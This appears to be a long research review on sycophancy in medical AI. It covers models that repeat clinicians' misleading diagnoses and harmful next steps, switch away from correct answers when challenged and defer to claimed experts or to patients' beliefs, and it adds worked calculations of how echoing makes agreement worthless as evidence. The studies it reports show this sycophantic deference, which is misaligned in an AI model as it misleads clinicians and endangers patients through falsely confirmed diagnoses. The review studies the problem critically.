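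A wrong list of diagnoses harms the patient through what the clinician does next. Lopez and colleagues wrote 259 misleading next steps for the 61 cases, and clinicians who rated them on a World Health Organization scale of potential harm judged 246 capable of harming the patient. On that scale, mild harm needs little more than observation or minor treatment, severe harm needs life-saving or other major treatment, and the top category covers steps that would probably cause or hasten death. Giving a blood thinner to the man with the aortic dissection would rank near the top of the scale.

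The table shows the percentage of these steps that models repeated after reading the misleading opinion. Except in the last row, a step counts as repeated if it appeared in at least one of the 20 answers.

| Model | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.8 | 87.9 | 90.2 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | 91.5 | 90.9 | 82.0 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59.3 | 48.5 | 37.7 | 25.9 |
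| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 39.0 | 34.3 | 31.1 | 11.1 |
| Average of all 21 variants | 58.4 | 54.6 | 41.0 | 32.1 |
| Average, in more than half of the answers | 21.8 | 23.0 | 9.7 | 5.3 |

A doctor usually asks once, not 20 times, so the upper rows overstate her chance of seeing any given step. The last row counts only steps that appeared in more than half of the answers, and its figures are much lower. Even by that count, GPT-4o and Llama are worrying, since they repeated 29.6% and 33.3% of the potentially fatal steps. However, the percentages imply that only 27 steps were potentially fatal, so Gemini's 11.1% is three steps.

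The table also includes steps that a model might have recommended without the clinician suggesting them. Lopez and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the overlap in the description-alone runs, which left an average increase in overlap with the harmful steps of 34.2 points for GPT-4o and about half a point at most for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini therefore seems to have made most of its harmful suggestions about as often when working alone, so it was probably not repeating the clinician in those cases.

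Fourteen of the 21 variants repeated fewer steps as the potential harm increased, which suggests that they did some checking. GPT-4o did very little checking and repeated severely harmful steps slightly more often than mildly harmful ones.

### Arguing with the model

Clinicians can also argue with a model after it has answered. To test how models respond, Lopez and colleagues took their lists of diagnoses that included the correct one and asked the model to commit to a single diagnosis. A simulated clinician then argued for the correct diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, or for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly. The researchers measured two qualities that a good adviser needs: corrigibility, the share of wrong choices that the model corrected, and resilience, the share of right choices that it kept.

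| Model | Wrong choices corrected (%) | Right choices abandoned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 97.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 93.5 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4 | 45.7 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26.3–27.5 | 5.6–7.3 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 11.9 | 6.6 |

Lopez and colleagues call the top three conformist. GPT-4o switched almost every time, so its agreement gives a doctor hardly any evidence that she is right. They call the bottom two dogmatic. GPT-5 with reasoning kept nearly all of its right answers but also rejected about three-quarters of the arguments that would have corrected a wrong one. A dogmatic model is less likely to complete a mutual deference loop, but a doctor who has found its mistake will struggle to get it to agree. Most variants fell between these extremes and accepted correct arguments more often than incorrect ones.

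In 20 of the 21 variants, the model switched more often to a wrong diagnosis that the specialists had found hard to dismiss than to one that the case contradicted or that no expert would have listed. But GPT-4o still switched 78.5% of the time to diagnoses that only a beginner would suggest. Llama switched almost every time, whatever the clinician proposed.

In most of these arguments, the clinician gave five reasons drawn from the case. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis in 45.7% of runs when she gave reasons for a plausible wrong one and, as one would hope, in only 16.5% when she gave none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer more often when she gave no reasons, with rates of 42.9% with reasons and 73.9% without. Claude Opus 4.5 showed a smaller difference in the same direction as Sonnet, 33.9% with reasons and 44.2% without, which disappeared when it reasoned more before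 answering.

Lopez and colleagues suggest that reasons give these models something to criticise, whereas a statement without reasons may seem authoritative. They did not test this explanation, but two other experiments fit it. In *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026), users challenged correct answers to medical questions with a false claim. Five models gave in 8.7% of the time when the user offered no evidence and 5.7% when the user cited invented expert guidelines. In their reasoning text, the models examined the invented evidence more closely when it came after an answer than when it came with the original question. *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 56% of its diagnoses after a user expressed mild confusion, compared with 3% for Gemini 3 Pro.

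Some models may be misled more by a brief suggestion than by one with supporting reasons. This matters in a busy emergency department, where a doctor is more likely to type "I think it's an embolism" than to set out five reasons.

### Is it reasonable to follow the clinician?

A model should still take a clinician's opinion seriously, because she has seen the patient. She may have noticed that he is grey and sweating, or that the pain began while he was lifting a box, without typing any of it. Her suspicion is then evidence of things the model can't observe. Suppose a model puts the chance of an embolism at 30%, and doctors like her suspect an embolism three times as often in patients who have one as in patients who don't. Her suspicion should raise the model's odds from 3:7 to 9:7, which is a probability of 56%.

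The averages seem to support the objection. Models' lists included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often with expert input, and only 5.4 points less often with misleading input. On those figures, showing a model the clinician's list would improve the model's list as long as the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis more than about 21% of the time, which most clinicians should manage.

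But the doctor already has her own list. When it contains the correct diagnosis, a model that copies it gives her no new candidate, though it may help her rank the ones she has. She needs the model to supply the correct diagnosis when her list lacks it, but in those cases her input makes the model less likely to name it. Suppose her list lacks the correct diagnosis for 20 of 100 patients, and the model working alone would name it for 14 of those 20. After seeing her list, the model would name it for about 13 with the average loss in Lopez and colleagues' experiment, and for eight with GPT-4o's loss.

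The objection also assumes that the clinician has information the model lacks. In the arguments, her reasons came from the same case description the model had been given, so they could point out a finding it had overlooked but could not add a new one. Nothing in the models' input showed that she had never met the patient, so some movement towards her view was defensible. But GPT-4o moved towards it 97% of the time, which was not defensible, because a model that accepts nearly every diagnosis is not evaluating them.

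Even a justified change in the model's ranking can mislead the doctor if the output doesn't disclose it. Suppose the output had explained that the findings fit a dissection best, but that embolism was ranked first because she had examined the man and suspected it. She would know that the ranking relied on her, and she might decide to scan the aorta anyway. Without that explanation, a list with embolism at the top looks like an independent analysis. If the agreement then makes her more confident, she counts her own bedside impression twice.

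In their experiment, Lopez and colleagues instructed models to work independently. A model that used the clinician's opinion as evidence was therefore not following the prompt, even if using that opinion might be sensible in other settings.

### When the suggestion comes from an expert

If models follow clinicians because clinicians tend to be right, they should defer more to users with more medical knowledge. Ping and colleagues tested this by having the same user claim to be a physician, a nurse, a medical student or a layperson. They ran 1.2 million trials using 500 general medical questions, rather than patients' cases, based on US National Institutes of Health websites. When the user challenged a correct answer, the models gave in 9.0% of the time if the user claimed to be a physician, 8.2% for a medical student, 5.8% for a nurse and 5.1% for a layperson.

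Physicians had the most influence, as the objection would predict, but students had almost as much as physicians and more than nurses, which is hard to explain. The models' deference was also less justified than the figures suggest, because their instructions contained the verified answer in half of the trials. Including the answer lowered the rate after a challenge only from 7.8% to 6.3%.

*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* tested in March 2026 whether five models, including ChatGPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, would adopt a wrong diagnosis suggested in the prompt. One version of each case said that the finding "is thought to be associated with" the wrong diagnosis, and another credited the same diagnosis to an oral and maxillofacial radiologist. The odds that a model adopted the diagnosis were nearly three times as high when it was credited to the radiologist.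 Average accuracy fell from 58.8% with neutral wording to 35.5% with the radiologist's supposed opinion.

The models' average stated confidence fell from 89.6% to 76.7%, much less than their accuracy did. With the radiologist's opinion in the prompt, their stated confidence was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so a clinician could not have used it to identify the answers that her suggestion had made wrong.

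RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* describes a larger effect on images. Nicholas Dietrich of the University of Toronto and colleagues gave ten models four-option questions in the style of radiology board exams. A confident, expert-like statement favouring a wrong answer cut average accuracy from 84.8% to 63.7% on text questions and from 59.5% to 14.6% on questions with an image. Guessing would have scored 25%, so the models must often have chosen the answer the statement recommended. The wording of the prompt seems to have overridden the image. The oral radiology experiment found no overall difference between image and text cases, so the larger effect on images may depend on the models or on the multiple-choice format.

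RYOrtho, an orthopaedics news outlet, describes a study by Arthur Perry and colleagues without identifying the user as a clinician or a patient. Two general-purpose models answered 78% of orthopaedic questions correctly without a hint and 48% with an incorrect one. Correct hints did not help, as accuracy with them was 71%, and the difference from 78% was small enough to be due to chance. When users stated a belief about a controversial topic, the models echoed it 56% of the time, contradicted it 32% of the time and expressed uncertainty 12% of the time.

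RYOrtho also gives a "sycophancy error rate" of 52%, which appears to count every wrong answer after an incorrect hint. The models got 22% wrong without one, so the hints account for about 30 percentage points. Lopez and colleagues made the same correction by running each case alone.

### Patients' beliefs and newer models

A patient's guess at the diagnosis usually gives a model less reason to change its answer than a doctor's does. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (*The Patient Is Always Right?*, 2026) tested how wrong such a guess can be before models reject it. They took 1,391 cases from exam questions and published case reports and rewrote them in the first person. A language model playing the patient then insisted on a diagnosis for three turns without adding any symptoms. The diagnosis might be correct, a close alternative, an unrelated disease, a problem in the wrong organ or a made-up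 disease.

Nine models adopted the patient's belief as the leading diagnosis in an average of 32.1% of conversations when it was a close alternative, and 23.2% when close, unrelated and invented diseases were counted together. Gemma 3 made the invented disease its leading diagnosis half of the time. Patients who claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had long dismissed were the most persuasive, and the models accepted their belief in 43.0% of conversations.

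Two of the nine, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, are the newest models in any of these experiments and power the free versions of two popular assistants. They did better than the other seven. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a close alternative in 10.7% of conversations and never adopted an invented disease. GPT-5.6 Luna adopted a close alternative in 15.7% and an invented disease in 2.8%. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, so these rates may differ with it on.

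Models that resisted the patient's diagnosis did not always keep their own. When the patient suggested a close alternative, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations, usually to one that neither it nor the patient had put first. When patients expressed doubt without naming a disease, the leading diagnosis changed in 65.0% of conversations across the nine models. An echo rate would miss these changes because it counts only switches to the diagnosis that the user suggested. The changes reduced accuracy on the exam cases, where both new models lost about 12 points when the patient insisted on a close alternative.

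Some apparent deference is instability in the model's answers. Manoranjan and colleagues included a patient who only asked a neutral follow-up question, and GPT-5.6 Luna still dropped 19.5% of the diagnoses in which it had expressed the highest confidence. Without that comparison, those changes would look like deference to the patient.

Some models resist pressure, though. In *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), simulated emergency patients demanded scans, antibiotics or opioids that guidelines advise against. Some of the 19 models gave in every time, but two never did in 75 conversations each. Newer and larger models were not consistently more resistant. The patients demanded tests or treatment rather than suggesting diagnoses, and the models' instructions included the relevant guidelines.

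We can't infer a rate for clinicians from these patient experiments. Models in the trials by Ping and colleagues complied more when the user claimed expertise, but the oral radiology paper cites a preprint in which vulnerable users, such as a medical student, had more influence than authority figures. That preprint reported an overall rate of only 7.1% for five leading models. The choice of questions may explain part of the disagreement. Ping and colleagues found that compliance varied more between questions than between models, so the same model could give in rarely in one test and often in another.

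The clinician experiments also need repeating on newer models. The newest models Lopez and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from late 2025, and the model that conformed most, GPT-4o, is older.

### Why models agree

Researchers often trace sycophancy to a stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers by how likely people are to prefer them. They then adjust the original model so that its answers score higher. If people tend to choose answers that agree with them, the reward model scores those answers higher, and training makes the original model more likely to agree with its users.

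Even a small preference for answers that agree with the clinician is enough to push a model toward agreeing. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the reward model's scores for the two answers. Suppose that people who have said they suspect an embolism choose the answer that agrees with them 60% of the time, even when the other is just as good. The reward model will then score the agreeing answer about 0.41 higher, because that gap produces a probability of 60%. The agreeing answer gets this higher score whether or not the patient has an embolism, and training pushes the model to give it.

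*Helpful, harmless, honest?* describes sycophancy as helpfulness taken to an extreme, because an answer that assumes the user is right looks more helpful. In RSNA's article, Dietrich says he thinks training rewards answers that follow confident phrasing, so models treat an authoritative tone as a sign of correctness. Lopez and colleagues add that developers tune general-purpose models mainly for consumers, who may welcome agreement that would be dangerous in a clinic.

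Lack of knowledge can't fully explain why models repeat what clinicians suggest. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* describes an experiment where five models could always match a drug's brand name to its generic name. The researchers then asked the models for things that made no sense, such as a note telling people to take acetaminophen because Tylenol, the same drug, had new side effects. Three GPT models complied every time. *When helpfulness backfires*, the paper behind that report, argues that models are probably even worse at resisting subtler errors. A clinician's suggested diagnosis is usually subtler than these requests, since it may well be correct.

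There is some direct evidence that training matters. Manoranjan and colleagues cite an experiment in which training models to be warmer made them endorse more false beliefs. In their own test, Gemma 3 changed its leading diagnosis in 79.2% of conversations about a close alternative, while MedGemma, a version with extra medical training, did so in 48.3%. Neither result isolates the effect of training on human approval, and none of the diagnostic experiments compared the same model before and after such training.

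A learned tendency to please the clinician may also explain open agreement better than it explains content steering. A language model generates each word from everything in its prompt, and in medical writing a suspected diagnosis usually comes up again. A model could therefore repeat the clinician's diagnoses simply because they are in the prompt. If so, training a model to keep its answer when challenged might do little to stop it from copying the clinician's list.

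Reasoning before answering can make a model either more or less likely to adopt a wrong suggestion. It reduced the harm from misleading lists in GPT-5 and Qwen3, but Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026), in *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, found that reasoning models with high accuracy on ordinary medical questions often used their reasoning to justify a wrong suggestion when the user stated it with authority. Similarly, Ping and colleagues noticed that when a user challenged a correct answer, models that questioned their earlier answer were more likely to abandon it.

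## Has the whole loop been observed in one diagnostic team?

No study published by late 2026 appears to have observed the whole loop, in which a clinician gives a model a wrong diagnosis, the model agrees, and she keeps that diagnosis in her final decision. The closest is a randomised trial in which a model repeated physicians' diagnoses and physicians said that using it made them more confident. The researchers did not examine whether the repetition and the added confidence occurred together when the physician was wrong.

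### Two workflows, six cases

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports how 70 US physicians, almost all in internal medicine, diagnosed written cases with a customised GPT-4. The customisation was a set of instructions to analyse the case independently, then compare the model's diagnoses with the physician's in a table showing where they agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis. The physician could then discuss the case with the model.

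The researchers randomly assigned sessions of up to five physicians to one of two workflows. In the AI-first workflow, the physician pasted the case into the model and could read its five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps before answering. In the clinician-first workflow, the physician worked alone with conventional resources such as PubMed and Google, wrote down her answers, and pasted them into the model with the case. She then read the output and could revise her answers.

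Each physician had an hour to complete up to six cases based on real patients. Goh and colleagues had used the same cases in the trial where access to GPT-4 barely helped. A full answer contained three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis, and up to three next steps. Physicians who did not know which workflow had produced an answer graded it on a 19-point scale. The analysis covered 254 completed cases, 108 AI-first and 146 clinician-first.

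Physicians scored 85% on average in the AI-first workflow and 82% in the clinician-first workflow, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The 75% is the clinician-first physicians' score before they consulted the model, not a separate group's. Nobody in the trial took a second look at a case without AI, so some of their improvement to 82% may come from the second look itself.

The three-point gap between the workflows could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points or more. But the AI-first physicians scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call the clinically actionable decisions. The two groups did about equally well on the evidence for and against each diagnosis.

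A mutual deference loop could have produced that 8.9-point difference, because a model that has been shown the physician's answers and repeats them gives her less new information than one that hasn't. However, the workflows also differed in whether the physician had committed to an answer before seeing the model's. People may be reluctant to change a diagnosis they have written down, and Everett and colleagues suggest that the AI is more persuasive when its answer comes first. The trial can't separate these explanations.

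Everett and colleagues give two scores for the AI working alone, 87% in the results and 90% in the abstract. The first is probably a mean and the second a median, since they call the 87% an average and mention a median of 89.5% in the discussion. If so, the abstract reports a median alongside the physicians' means. Both figures are based on only 30 of the model's answers, five for each case, and the difference from physicians using the AI was not statistically significant.

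### Did the model reason independently?

The model was instructed to complete its own analysis "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input". When the researcher who ran the sessions looked at the transcripts, the model did not seem to be following this instruction. Everett and colleagues then ran a check they had not planned.

They sampled 29 conversations from each workflow, all about two of the six cases. For each conversation, they took three diagnoses that a clinician-first physician had written before consulting the AI, and used GPT-4o to check which of them also appeared in the model's analysis. In the clinician-first conversations, the model's input had included those diagnoses. For the AI-first conversations, the researchers used diagnoses from clinician-first physicians who had worked on the same case, which the model had not been given. The AI-first physicians' own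 answers could not serve as a baseline because they wrote them after seeing the model's.

All three diagnoses appeared in the model's output in 14 of the clinician-first conversations (48%) and one of the AI-first conversations (3%). The overlap in next steps was complete in 15 clinician-first conversations (52%) and seven AI-first ones (24%). The gap for diagnoses is far too large to be chance, but the gap for next steps is less certain with so few conversations.

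The check probably misses some steering because it counts only complete overlap, so it would not count a model that repeated two of the physician's three diagnoses. Six clinician-first physicians also departed from the instructions, sometimes by pasting in the case without their answers. If any of their conversations were in the sample, they could have lowered the 48%. But the check did not separate right diagnoses from wrong ones, so it can't show how often the model repeated a mistake.

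### Replaying the physicians' answers

Lopez and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the trial's, gave the first answers of 28 of the trial's clinicians to GPT-4o again, using the trial's instructions. The replay covered all six cases and 92 sets of answers, and ran the model with and without each set, as in the team's main study. Including the clinician's answers raised the share of runs that listed at least three of the clinician's diagnoses from 8.3% to 79.4%, and the share that listed at least three of the clinician's next steps from 12.6% to 75.2%.

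In 25 of the 92 replayed sets, the clinician had not listed the correct diagnosis and had left out the next steps needed to reach it. The table shows how often the model named the correct diagnosis in these 25 sets. The clinicians made these mistakes themselves, whereas Lopez and colleagues wrote the misleading lists used in their main study.

| Case | Clinicians who missed the diagnosis | Model alone (%) | Model after reading their answers (%) |
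|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 8 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 4 | 100 | 77.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 9 | 90.0 | 2.2 |

Across all 25, the model's success rate fell from 96% to 61%, but nearly all of that drop came from Case 6, where the clinician's list practically determined the model's. The model named the correct diagnosis in 98% of runs after reading the answers of the five other clinicians who had included it, but a clinician who had missed it would have received a second opinion that missed it too.

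In Case 2, eight clinicians missed the diagnosis and the model named it every time. The same model, with the same instructions, gave a useful second opinion there but only echoed the clinicians in Case 6. Case 6 was the only one in which the model working alone ever left out the correct diagnosis, so the findings may have pointed to it less clearly. If that is the reason, a model is most likely to miss what the clinician missed in harder cases, where the clinician most needs help, but two cases are too few to establish this.

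### What the physicians did with the output

No clinician saw the output of the replay, so evidence about the clinicians' side of the loop must come from the trial. After the session, 96% of AI-first physicians and 97% of clinician-first physicians agreed that seeing the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their differential diagnosis. This was one question about the whole session, so it doesn't show whether they became more confident when they were wrong. It also doesn't suggest that echoing was responsible, because the AI-first physicians were about as likely to report more confidence, although the model had produced its first analysis without seeing their opinions.

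Most clinician-first physicians used the model for more than confirming what they had written. A third of them typed in only the case and their answers, but all of these physicians still changed something after reading its output. On the four-point scale for actionable decisions, scores rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. These add up to 147, one more than the number of clinician-first cases. In eight cases the score rose from zero to full marks, so the model helped even though the physician had given it poor answers.

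False confirmations would mostly be among the 83 cases in which the score did not change. The 12 cases in which it fell, about 8% of the total, don't measure them, because there the physician changed her answer instead of keeping it. Physicians already had full marks in 61 cases before they saw the AI's output, and at most 12 of those can have fallen, so in roughly 22 to 34 of the unchanged cases the score could have improved but did not.

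In those cases, the model may have repeated the physician's wrong diagnosis, or it may have offered the right one and she rejected it. Or she may have had the right diagnosis but lost a mark for a next step. Everett and colleagues do not report what the model told these physicians.

The researchers have the physician's first and final answers and the model's output for every clinician-first case. Among the cases where the physician was wrong at first, they could compare how often she kept her diagnosis when the model repeated it and when it did not. But the comparison would be hard to interpret. If models repeat wrong diagnoses more often on hard cases, and physicians also keep them more often on hard cases, the two would be correlated even if the model's repetition had no effect on the physician.

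### The experiment that is missing

Randomising whether the model receives the clinician's opinion would solve this problem. Each clinician would first record her diagnosis and her confidence in it. For each case, a computer would then randomly give the model either the patient's findings alone or the findings and her opinion. She would read the model's answer in the same format either way, without knowing whether the model had received her opinion, and then record her final diagnosis and confidence.

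The main comparison would use only cases where the clinician's first diagnosis was wrong. Because she recorded it before randomisation, these cases should be alike in both groups except for what the model was given. If clinicians kept more wrong diagnoses, or became surer of them, when the model had been given their opinion, the experiment would have shown the whole loop.

Researchers could also generate both versions of the model's answer for every case and show the clinician only one. This would show which answers her opinion had changed and whether the harm was concentrated in those cases. Cases in which she was right at first would matter too, because a model that was not given her correct diagnosis may be more likely to lead her to abandon it. A third group that took a second look without AI would show how many wrong diagnoses clinicians correct by themselves.

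The size of the effect would depend on how often the model echoes the clinician and how much its agreement influences the clinician. Suppose clinicians are wrong at first in 100 cases. A model that hasn't seen their opinions agrees with the wrong diagnosis in 30 of them, and one that has seen them agrees in 60. If clinicians keep 90% of wrong diagnoses when the model agrees and 40% when it disagrees, 55 wrong diagnoses remain with the first model and 70 with the second. The loop adds 15 errors, which is the 30 extra agreements multiplied by the 50-point difference in how often clinicians keep their diagnosis. If either the number of extra agreements or that difference is close to zero, the loop does almost no harm.

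Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the trial by Everett and colleagues. If clinicians kept 60% of their wrong diagnoses in one group and 40% in the other, researchers would need about 95 initially wrong cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 27% of initial diagnoses were wrong, as in the replay, the experiment would need about 700 cases in total, nearly five times as many as the trial's clinician-first group had. It would need somewhat more than that because each clinician would contribute several cases. Choosing harder cases would reduce the number.

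Two pieces of work from autumn 2026 come close to this design. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians either saw an AI's suggestions or worked while the AI ran hidden in the background. When the AI was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched its error in 29 of 51 consultations with the suggestions visible and in 19 of 47 with them hidden, a difference that could be due to chance. The hidden AI is a valuable control because it shows how often physicians made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its suggestions. But the experiment varied what the physician saw, not what the model saw.

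Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals record clinicians' unaided diagnoses, run a model on the same cases, and count how often both are wrong. To their knowledge, no one has published such a count from a hospital's own cases. They would then repeat the count with clinicians using the model. Comparing the two counts would show whether shared errors increase in practice, but without randomisation it would not show whether echoing caused the increase.

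### The nearest evidence from outside medicine

Psychologists have run a similar experiment to the missing one, using a number puzzle. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people often guess something narrower, such as "add two each time". Over three rounds, participants stated their guess, rated how likely it was to be right, and received another sequence from an AI.

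The researchers randomly varied how the AI chose its sequences. Some participants got random even numbers unrelated to their guess, and 29.5% of them found the rule. Others used GPT-5.1 with no special instructions about which sequences to show, and only 5.9% of them found it. Confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points out of 100 in the GPT-5.1 group and fell by 56.8 in the group with random sequences.

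Another group received sequences that the AI had chosen to fit their guess, such as 8-10-12 for someone who had guessed "add two". Confidence rose by 10.5 points among those in this group who never found the rule. The AI told them nothing false, since 8-10-12 does obey the rule, but it never showed them a sequence that would have exposed their mistake.

A mutual deference loop would produce this pattern, and the experiment randomised whether the AI's contribution depended on the person's opinion. But the puzzle is very different from diagnosis. Participants had no expertise to rely on and little at stake, and a random sequence will often clearly contradict a narrow guess. An independent medical opinion may contradict a wrong diagnosis less clearly, or make the same mistake.

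In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied a slower loop that runs through training data. Fifty people looked briefly at groups of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition system trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. The system exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent, and leaning towards the more common answer improved its predictions.

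New participants then judged groups of faces, saw the system's answer for each and decided whether to change their own. They chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time before using the system and 61.4% of the time by the last block of trials. They gave these answers before seeing the system's response to each group, so the system had changed how they judged new faces, not just whether they deferred to it. This drift did not occur when the answers came from other people instead of the AI.

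Participants changed their answer in 32.7% of trials when the AI disagreed with them and in 0.3% when it agreed. In a separate experiment, people who saw no one else's answer changed theirs in about 4% of trials. The AI's agreement therefore seems to have prevented even the few changes people would have made on their own, as a false confirmation would.

The system in this experiment never saw the current participant's answer, so it could not echo it. It also learned its bias from different people than the ones it influenced. The experiment therefore supports the claims that people adopt an AI's bias and that an AI can learn bias from human training labels, but not that the two echo each other within one conversation. It also doesn't show that AI influence is harmful in general. In another task, where participants estimated the direction of moving dots, an accurate algorithm improved their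 estimates as much as a biased one distorted them, though participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

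## When does agreement between clinician and AI stop being evidence?

An AI's agreement is evidence for a diagnosis only if the AI would probably have disagreed with a wrong one. An AI that copies the clinician agrees with her whether she is right or wrong, so its agreement is weaker evidence. A small calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how quickly agreement loses its value as evidence.

### A worked example

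A clinician makes the correct diagnosis with probability c = 0.75, and an AI working alone does so with probability m = 0.80. Their errors are independent, and when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong diagnosis with probability w = 0.2. With probability e, the AI echoes the clinician, returning her diagnosis regardless of the findings. Otherwise it works alone.

If the clinician is right, the AI can agree by echoing her, with probability e, or by reaching the correct diagnosis itself, with probability m when it doesn't echo her. The probability of agreement is then e + (1 − e)m. If she is wrong, the AI can agree by echoing her or by making the same mistake, which has probability w when the AI's own diagnosis is wrong. The probability of agreement is then e + (1 − e)(1 − m)w. Agreement should multiply the odds that she is right by the first probability divided by the second.

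Suppose a clinician and an AI that never echoes her diagnose the same 1,000 patients. The clinician is right about 750 of them, and the AI agrees on 600 of those. She is wrong about the other 250, and the AI makes the same mistake on 10 of those. When the two agree, she is right in 600 of 610 cases, or 98.4%. Her odds of being right are 3 to 1 before she consults the AI and 60 to 1 after it agrees, a 20-fold increase.

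If the AI copies the clinician's diagnosis half the time, it agrees with 675 of her correct diagnoses and 130 of her wrong ones. Agreement now multiplies the odds that she is right by only 1.73, and she is right in 83.9% of the cases where they agree.

| Probability of echoing (e) | Agreements when she is right | Agreements when she is wrong | Factor | Justified confidence after agreement | Excess confidence if she assumes e = 0 | Wrong diagnoses challenged |
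|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 10 | 20 | 98.4% | 0 points | 96% |
| 0.1 | 615 | 34 | 6.03 | 94.8% | 3.6 points | 86.4% |
| 0.25 | 638 | 70 | 3.04 | 90.1% | 8.3 points | 72% |
| 0.5 | 675 | 130 | 1.73 | 83.9% | 14.5 points | 48% |
| 1 | 750 | 250 | 1 | 75% | 23.4 points | 0% |

A clinician who doesn't know about the echoing will be 98.4% confident after every agreement. At e = 0.5, she expects to be wrong in about one of every 61 cases where the AI agrees, but is actually wrong in about one in six.

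A small amount of echoing causes most of the harm. If the AI echoes the clinician in just one case in ten, the number of wrong diagnoses it confirms more than triples, from 10 to 34, because an independent AI rarely repeats her mistakes. She is unlikely to notice, because echoing also makes the AI agree with her more often. At e = 0.5 it agrees with her on 805 patients instead of 610, and if she thinks she is usually right, she could take this as a sign of a better AI.

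Echoing makes the AI's disagreements rarer but no less informative. Without echoing, the AI disagrees with 150 of the clinician's correct diagnoses and 240 of her wrong ones, so she is right in 38.5% of the cases where they disagree. At e = 0.5, both numbers halve and the percentage stays the same. A clinician who suspects echoing should therefore discount the AI's agreement but still take its disagreement seriously.

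The probability e that the AI copies the clinician's diagnosis is higher than the measured echo rate, because the AI would have agreed with some of the copied diagnoses anyway. At e = 0.5, agreement rises from 61% to 80.5%, so the measured echo rate is only 19.5%. Dividing that rate by 39%, the share of cases in which the AI alone would have disagreed, gives e.

### When deference on both sides adds up

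Echoing leaves more wrong diagnoses in place only under certain conditions. Most basically, the AI must see the clinician's opinion before it answers. If it doesn't, e is zero, however strongly the AI tends to agree with users.

For agreement to mislead the clinician, she also has to treat it as independent. Suppose she stops investigating once she is 95% sure. At e = 0.5, agreement justifies only 83.9% confidence, so a clinician who understood this would still order the scan of the aorta in the chest pain case, while one who assumed independence would be 98.4% sure and would stop.

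Finally, disagreement has to be the only thing that triggers a review. Under that rule, the hospital reviews 240 of the 250 wrong diagnoses when the AI is independent, 120 at e = 0.5 and none at e = 1. An independent AI would produce 390 disagreements. If the hospital instead reviewed that many patients at random, it would find about 98 wrong diagnoses at any level of echoing. Reviewing disagreements finds many more errors when the AI is independent, but random review finds more once e passes about 0.6.

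Echoing misleads a clinician less if she is usually right. With c = 0.95, she makes only 50 wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients, and echoing at e = 0.5 raises the number that the AI confirms from 2 to 26, compared with a rise from 10 to 130 for the less accurate clinician. Her excess confidence is also smaller, at 2.7 points instead of 14.5, because she was nearly certain before she asked. But the same clinician may be right 95% of the time about routine chest infections and much less often about a rare disease, where she is also more likely to want a second opinion.

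An AI that holds its ground helps by keeping e low, but one that never changes its answer also keeps its own mistakes.

### Hard cases look like echoing

So far the clinician and the AI have made their errors independently, but in practice some patients are hard for both.

Of the 1,000 patients, 800 are straightforward cases and 200 are hard ones. The clinician is right in 90% of the straightforward cases and 15% of the hard ones, while the AI is right in 95% and 20%. Their overall accuracies are still 75% and 80%, and the AI never sees her opinion. But they now make the same wrong diagnosis in 28 cases instead of 10, because their errors fall on the same patients more often.

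Hard cases also tend to have a tempting wrong answer, as embolism was for the man with the dissection. If the clinician and the AI choose the same wrong diagnosis in half of the hard cases that both get wrong, false agreements rise to 69, and agreement justifies 90.9% confidence. An AI that echoed the clinician a quarter of the time would produce almost the same results, with 70 false agreements and 90.1% confidence.

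In the hard group, agreement is evidence against the clinician's diagnosis. She and the AI agree on the correct diagnosis in 6 cases and on a wrong one in 68, so she is right in 8% of the cases where they agree, down from 15% before she asked the AI. An AI that gives the tempting wrong answer more often than the correct one makes the wrong answer look better supported.

Agreement figures alone can't show whether shared errors come from the AI echoing the clinician or from hard cases, so researchers have to run the AI again without her opinion. The two problems also need different remedies. Hiding her opinion from the AI would do nothing about the 69 shared errors. To avoid those, she would need different information, such as another test or a colleague who examines the patient.

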